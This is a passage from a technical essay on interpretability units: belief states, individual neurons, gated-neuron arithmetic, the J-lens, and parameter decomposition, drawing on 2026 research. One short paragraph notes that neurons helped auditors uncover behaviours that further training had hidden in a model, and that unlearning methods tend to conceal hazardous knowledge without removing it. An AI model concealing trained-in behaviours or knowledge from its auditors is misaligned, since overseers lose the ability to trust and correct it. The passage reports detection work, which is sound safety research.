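"Quantum" here describes the mathematics of the data. The networks run on ordinary hardware and can store a point in a disk as two numbers. Simulating N quantum bits could take up to 4ᴺ dimensions, so Riechers and colleagues don't expect neural networks to replace quantum computers.

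The wider class makes the theory independent of any particular HMM and keeps the number of dimensions small. But Simplex acknowledges that beliefs of this kind are harder to interpret, since they may no longer be probabilities of anything.

### Too many states for a residual stream

Shai told Filan that the smallest generator of all the text on the internet would be far too large for the residual stream of even the biggest model. A joint belief about just 20 yes-or-no facts would need more than a million dimensions.

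Small transformers do learn factored beliefs, so the natural reply is that a model holds a separate belief about each of the 20 facts. But each belief is then a single number along a direction, such as the probability that a text is in French. This is almost exactly what the linear representation hypothesis describes, so for yes-or-no variables belief states no longer replace features, though they can still explain why the direction exists and what the number means.

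That meaning can be tested. If the number is a probability, it should level off once a text is obviously French, however much more French follows. If it keeps growing, the model may be storing log-odds, or the intensity of something. For variables with three or more possible values, the belief takes up a small subspace, and the theory can also predict the shape inside it.

Factoring also brings back the problem of choosing a decomposition. In the experiments, researchers combined processes they knew were conditionally independent. The language, topic and tone of real text are related, and nothing marks where one factor ends and the next begins. A defender could answer that the choice isn't arbitrary because the data determine which variables are nearly independent. That seems right in principle, but researchers would still need a method for finding those variables in text.

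A network with limited capacity may also merge nearby belief states, which loses little accuracy because they give similar predictions. Shai pictures this compression as a fractal getting fuzzier. Riechers and Shai point to work by Sarah Marzen and others on how much accuracy a predictor loses when it has too little memory.

### Models that predict imperfectly

Blurring is harder to accept as an explanation when a network's errors are large or systematic. Stefan Heimersheim, in *StefanHex's Shortform*, argues that interpretability should look for the features a model has learned, not the ones in the data. A commenter replied that a theory may predict the ideal features correctly even if a real network hasn't yet converged to them, and gave a randomly initialised network as the extreme case. Heimersheim agreed that no network will be clean, and thought it too early to say whether this is a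 serious problem. Neither was discussing belief states, but the ideal predictor's beliefs are a clear example of features in the data.

One way to defend belief states is to define them by the model's own predictions. Two contexts would then share a belief if the model gives the same probabilities to every continuation, whether or not those probabilities are correct. This definition naturally describes a model with a mistaken view of the world as having mistaken beliefs. But every network has beliefs in this sense, even a random one. Researchers also lose the main attraction of belief states, which was that they could be derived from the data before looking at the model.

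Heimersheim pushes activations in various directions and measures how strongly the model responds. A student working with Heimersheim summarised the responses with a number that would be 2 if no direction were special to the model. The number was about 2.3 for steering vectors and dictionary directions, while random directions showed no such effect. The measure isn't foolproof, since a direct search for high values turns up pathological directions. It would still be a useful check on a belief subspace, because it requires almost no data and doesn't assume that the network predicts well.

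### Training for something other than prediction

The argument that a network must represent belief states depends on the network being trained to predict. Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, often by rewarding helpful answers or correct solutions, so the argument may not apply to the finished model.

Part of the argument carries over to choosing actions. An agent that can't see the state of its surroundings can still act as well as possible by using its belief about that state, a standard result in decision theory. But acting well may require much less than predicting everything. In Li and colleagues' experiment, further training on actions left part of a belief almost fully decodable but greatly reduced that part's influence on the model's choices. A researcher who treated the whole belief as the unit would overestimate how much of it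 the model's choices depend on.

Simplex suggests that the sources of a model's training text include different personas, and that a prompt changes the model's belief about which persona is writing. A defender of belief states could describe later training as a large increase in the initial probability of one persona, such as a helpful assistant, which could leave the rest of the belief geometry mostly unchanged. Researchers could test this by training Ray and colleagues' transformer further on only one of its two sources. If later training mainly changes these initial probabilities, the cone for the other source should usually stay small but keep its shape, and grow again when the context strongly favours that source.

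This account is less useful when rewards produce behaviour that no source in the original text displayed. The original data then no longer determine what the model should believe about its own next token, so researchers would have to derive the belief geometry from the rewards as well as the data.

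## Neurons and weight components as the unit

Belief states come from the data, and dictionaries and manifolds come from the activations. Researchers can instead take their units from the network itself, using either its neurons or pieces of its weight matrices. This approach gained support in 2026, partly because one of the researchers who had reported the neuron that responds to both cats and cars concluded that the field had misread the evidence.

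### The case against starting from activations

An activation depends on both the network's weights and its input, so a pattern in a set of activations may come from either. In Chughtai and Bushnaq's example, the inputs lie on a curve, and researchers could easily mistake that pattern in the data for a unit of the model.

A sum of directions can also leave out variables that the network uses. Suppose a model represents a cat as "furry" plus "small" plus a few other attributes, and in the next layer one neuron responds to anything furry and another responds only to cats. The network uses both variables, but the attributes already add up to the whole activation, so adding a "cat" direction would count them twice. A dictionary therefore has to leave out either "cat" or the attributes.

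Defenders of dictionaries could find out what information later layers use and choose the dictionary accordingly. Critics reply that finding this out is most of the work of interpreting the network, and that a method that depends on it no longer works from activations alone.

Neurons avoid some of these problems. Everyone who studies a network gets the same list of neurons, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can differ in more than half of their latents. An MLP's output is also exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so there is no reconstruction error. Sparse autoencoders can have large reconstruction errors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict no better than a model trained with less than a tenth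 of the compute.

Individual neurons are hard to understand, and early results were poor. In 2023, Bricken's team rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. That year, a project Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### InceptionV1 revisited

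In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are legible after all. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, revisits the evidence in *Zoom In*, an article Cammarata co-wrote. *Zoom In* described a circuit that seemed to store information about cars in a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron computes the weighted sum that would recover it, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. A probe can find information about cars in a weighted sum of dog neurons even if the network never computes that sum.

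Cammarata also has a different explanation for the messy neurons in InceptionV1's later layers, which is that architectural problems made these layers overflow and weak tools made them look even less coherent. When Cammarata's group first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret, although the model's size and training data stayed the same. This is a strong argument that a shortage of neurons was not the cause, because the improved model has no more neurons.

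Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions were interpretable too, although they should have been the hardest to interpret if networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. Their neurons covered broader concepts, so a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for specific cars.

Even if every neuron in a network has a single clear function, there can still be crowding elsewhere in the network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. Cammarata's result is therefore compatible with the tightly packed intersections in TaxiGPT's residual stream, and it doesn't show that TaxiGPT has no superposition.

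### How a neuron grows offshoots

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that its inputs had nothing in common. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that they were expanding to reasonable, related inputs.

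If this is right, researchers can get some idea of what else a neuron will respond to from its main role, which they could not do if features were packed arbitrarily. But the explanation is easy to overuse, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts. Olah and colleagues considered whether the resemblance between car headlights and eyes explained the cat-and-car neuron, and rejected the idea. Someone could now revive it as a step in the neuron's development. Researchers can partly guard against this by checking training records to see whether a later role actually developed from an earlier one. It would also help to know how often people find a plausible link between the roles of two randomly chosen neurons.

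In language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

These figures depend on how far below a neuron's strongest activations researchers look. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and his associates, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions because the researchers' tool analyzed only the preceding text. They later noticed that the neuron often detects that the next word will be "boat". Because the models, tools and thresholds all differ, the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner networks have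 become.

### Gated neurons

A gated neuron explains why the two poles need separate labels. Current language models mostly use such neurons in place of the simple ReLU kind. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of its input x, one with gate weights g and one with weights u. In the common SwiGLU design, its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector.

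| Gate sum, g · x | Other sum, u · x | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 | 7.86w |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 | −7.86w |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.14w |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.14w |

When the gate sum is positive, the gate is open and the neuron's output can be large in either of two opposite directions. When the gate sum is well below zero, the output is usually very small. Activations are therefore rarely exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which ones are small enough to ignore.

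### Removing the weak activations

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how few activations a larger model needs, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

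In each layer, the experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. If loss falls roughly with the 0.05 power of compute, an early rule of thumb for language models, training with a little over half as much compute would produce about the same rise. That is much better than Bushnaq's estimate for a sparse autoencoder at one layer, though the two figures come from different models and calculations.

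The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed still rose:

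| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This doesn't contradict the original result, since sparsity is a proportion. But explaining a single token of Gemma's output could still mean considering up to 286,000 neurons, even with a perfect description of each one.

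Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert untouched because it is always on. When inneratom-ai counted this shared expert, the proportion of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together could reduce this to 12%.

Expert neurons may look clean partly because the router selects their tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

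### Modes

Two texts that look unrelated to a reader may activate a neuron for the same reason. Tigges and colleagues therefore sorted a neuron's behaviour by its role in the network's computation. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used the result. They clustered these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect.

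One neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare mode in which it responds to tornadoes. The words look alike, and Colorado has tornadoes, so either spelling or meaning could explain the combination. The texts that activate the neuron aren't enough to tell which. Studying its circuits might help, since shared inputs from neurons that detect parts of words would suggest spelling.

To count a neuron's modes, though, researchers need a way to decide when two circuits are the same. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that they lack a clear account of how to separate one circuit from another. A neuron could have one mode under a loose standard and several under a strict one, just as "dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds.

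A clustering method can also find groups where none exist, so Tigges and colleagues included baselines that use random directions. A random direction mixes many neurons, and no nonlinearity in the network acts on it separately. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the method would be creating the groups itself. This risk is real, because the frozen random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored well at identifying concepts.

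If neurons are the right unit, they should also do better than directions chosen with some care. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared them with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. Cammarata could reply that old architectures are where we should expect messy neurons, but a comparison in a modern model would be a better answer.

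### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this test fairly easy, because most of it will be unrelated to the description. The figure is also a poor guide to how often passages flagged using the description would strongly activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for those passages and for the rest. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages but wrongly flag 495 others.

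A harder test asked the judge to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, substituted the predicted activations, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss this reversed. The predictions achieved 73% of the best possible reduction. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible substitute lowered it by 0.08, these predictions would lower it by about 0.058. This is better evidence than detection because it checks the strength of each activation and its effect on the model, but it applies only to strong activations.

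A model also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Writing such text requires some understanding of what activates the neuron, although the text that activates a neuron most may be unlike the text on which the network normally uses it.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, study what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They treat this output as a steering vector that the context switches on.

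The main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It promotes "John" when a question is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John. The neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions if we looked only at its inputs, but its contribution is the same in both cases. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of its output vector.

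To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the matrix that normally turns final activations into scores for tokens. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning at both layers. The J-lens first estimates how the layers in between would change the activation:

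J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The matrix ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ records how much each entry of a final activation changes when each entry of an activation at layer ℓ changes slightly. The average covers the token itself, all later tokens in the same text, and 1,000 different texts. The lens then gives

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

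Suppose a neuron writes the vector (1, 0), the later layers on average turn this into (0, 1), and (0, 1) is the final direction for "John". The logit lens gives "John" a score of 0, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. The J-lens first applies the later layers' average change, so it gives "John" a score of 1. Averaging over many texts shows what a vector generally makes the model likely to output, rather than its effect in one sentence.

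Using this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against one natural way to mix concepts, in which, for example, one neuron writes "cat" plus "car" and another writes "cat" minus "car". When both are equally active, "car" cancels and only "cat" remains, so the layer's output is clear even though each neuron writes a mixture. If networks commonly worked this way, most neurons should show two unrelated concepts in the lens.

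However, the result depends on the lens detecting both concepts. The lens reads concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. According to the paper that introduced it, most of what a model represents lies outside the small set of concepts the lens detects. A neuron could therefore write "John" together with something the lens can't detect. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the lens on an older model. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which discards groups of activations that give poor readings and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

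Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The J-lens is used to correct for changes between layers. The finding is compatible with that use if most of the change happens near the beginning and end of the model, as the lens's own readings suggest.

### Facts and hidden behaviours

Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If the fact had its own neuron, switching off that one would be enough. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still follow how the model recalled it. A fact may therefore be spread over many neurons that are each still interpretable.

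Neurons have the practical advantage of needing no further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. In addition, they helped show that most of the tested methods for "unlearning" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

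Neurons don't need to be the fundamental unit to be useful in these ways, and usefulness may be the more pressing standard. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into components to research that can help with safety sooner.

### Reading the connections

To understand a network as a program, researchers need the connections between neurons as well as the neurons' labels. If an earlier neuron writes the vector w to the residual stream and a later one reads from it with weights u, the direct connection between them is u · w (ignoring the rescaling between layers). This product is almost never exactly zero, because hundreds of thousands of neurons share a few thousand dimensions. Many pairs of neurons will therefore be connected even though they are never active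 on the same text.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections between interpretable parts that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harmful to it. Such weights would remain even with a perfect list of features, because the features would still have to connect through the narrow residual stream. They therefore score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

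Parameter decomposition takes the weights themselves as the thing to divide. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and others have developed several versions, and Goodfire listed *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* among its research in June 2025. The idea is to write a weight matrix as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

that meets three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Without the condition about simplicity, the entire matrix could count as one component.

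The 2025 version trains the components along with a rule that predicts which of them are needed for each input. During training, it reduces the components predicted to be unneeded by random amounts and penalises any change in the network's output, because removing an irrelevant component, partly or fully, should not affect the output.

In the toy model that stores five features in a pentagon, the matrix W has one column for each feature's direction, so we can split it into five components that each keep a single column. When the columns have a squared length of 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, an input that contains only feature A needs only the component for A. If we instead split W into its two rows, one for each hidden dimension, inputs would often need both components. The split into columns uses fewer components, so the method should select it.

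Now compare two inputs that produce exactly the same activation:

| Input | Activation | Output | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with value 0.618 | 0.618 W_B | B with value 0.447 | B |
| A and C, each with value 1 | 0.618 W_B | B with value 0.447 | A, B and C |

Someone who studies only the activation will see B in both rows. The weight components show that the second input contained A and C, and that the network treated their sum as B. Here, the activation alone can't show how the network made its mistake.

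The method still depends partly on the data, because whether a component is needed "for any one input" depends on which inputs researchers try. For example, if the data include red cubes, blue cubes and red eggs but no blue eggs, a linear layer can be split so that each object needs only one component, and the method may produce this split instead of one based on colour and shape. Adding blue eggs rules out the split by object, because any component that responds to red cubes but ignores red eggs and blue cubes must also respond to blue eggs.

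### Different standards for an interpretable neuron

Researchers judge whether a neuron is "interpretable" by several criteria, which can give different results. The John neuron has one meaning if we judge it by its output and two if we judge it by the subjects of the texts that activate it. A neuron could also have a single mode but activate too often for its description to be very useful, or have five rare modes that are each clear. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% therefore measure different things, and neither is the share of a model's computation that people understand.

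The choice of texts also affects whether a neuron looks interpretable. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes neurons in Gemma 2 2B that seemed polysemantic when examined on one prompt at a time. Some became interpretable when the researcher compared their activations across prompts that differed only slightly. Such comparisons can reveal a real distinction, but they also give researchers more chances to find texts that fit a neat label. Researchers should therefore test a description on texts chosen by someone who hasn't seen it. The group inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

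### Circles, curves and beliefs in terms of neurons

A list of accurately labeled neurons may still omit the pattern that explains them. One could label each of the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the sums that activate it, but no single label would show that the neurons work together on circles. Likewise, a correct description of one neuron in the modular addition network covers a single slice without showing that it is part of an integral.

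Neurons still have an advantage here over a bare list of dictionary labels. If seven neurons each wrote a different weekday, the angles between their output vectors would encode the order of the days, and later neurons would read that order through their weights. Someone who copied all the neurons and weights would also copy this circle of days, but would still have to notice it to explain why an edit that moves Monday forward leads to Tuesday.

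Some geometric operations don't take place in neurons. When Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the character count with the line width, the rotation happens in attention heads, which multiply by matrices and have no neurons. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model: something like block-sparse dictionaries for the residual stream, parameter decomposition for attention, and more direct study of MLPs, which are already fairly sparse.

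Research on belief states has a similar gap, but researchers could study it in a very small network. Piotrowski and colleagues have no equation for how the MLP in their single-layer Mess3 transformers corrects the approximate belief that attention produces. The MLP's neurons make this correction, so researchers could record where in the belief triangle each neuron is active and in which direction it pushes the belief, then test whether those pushes add up to the correction.
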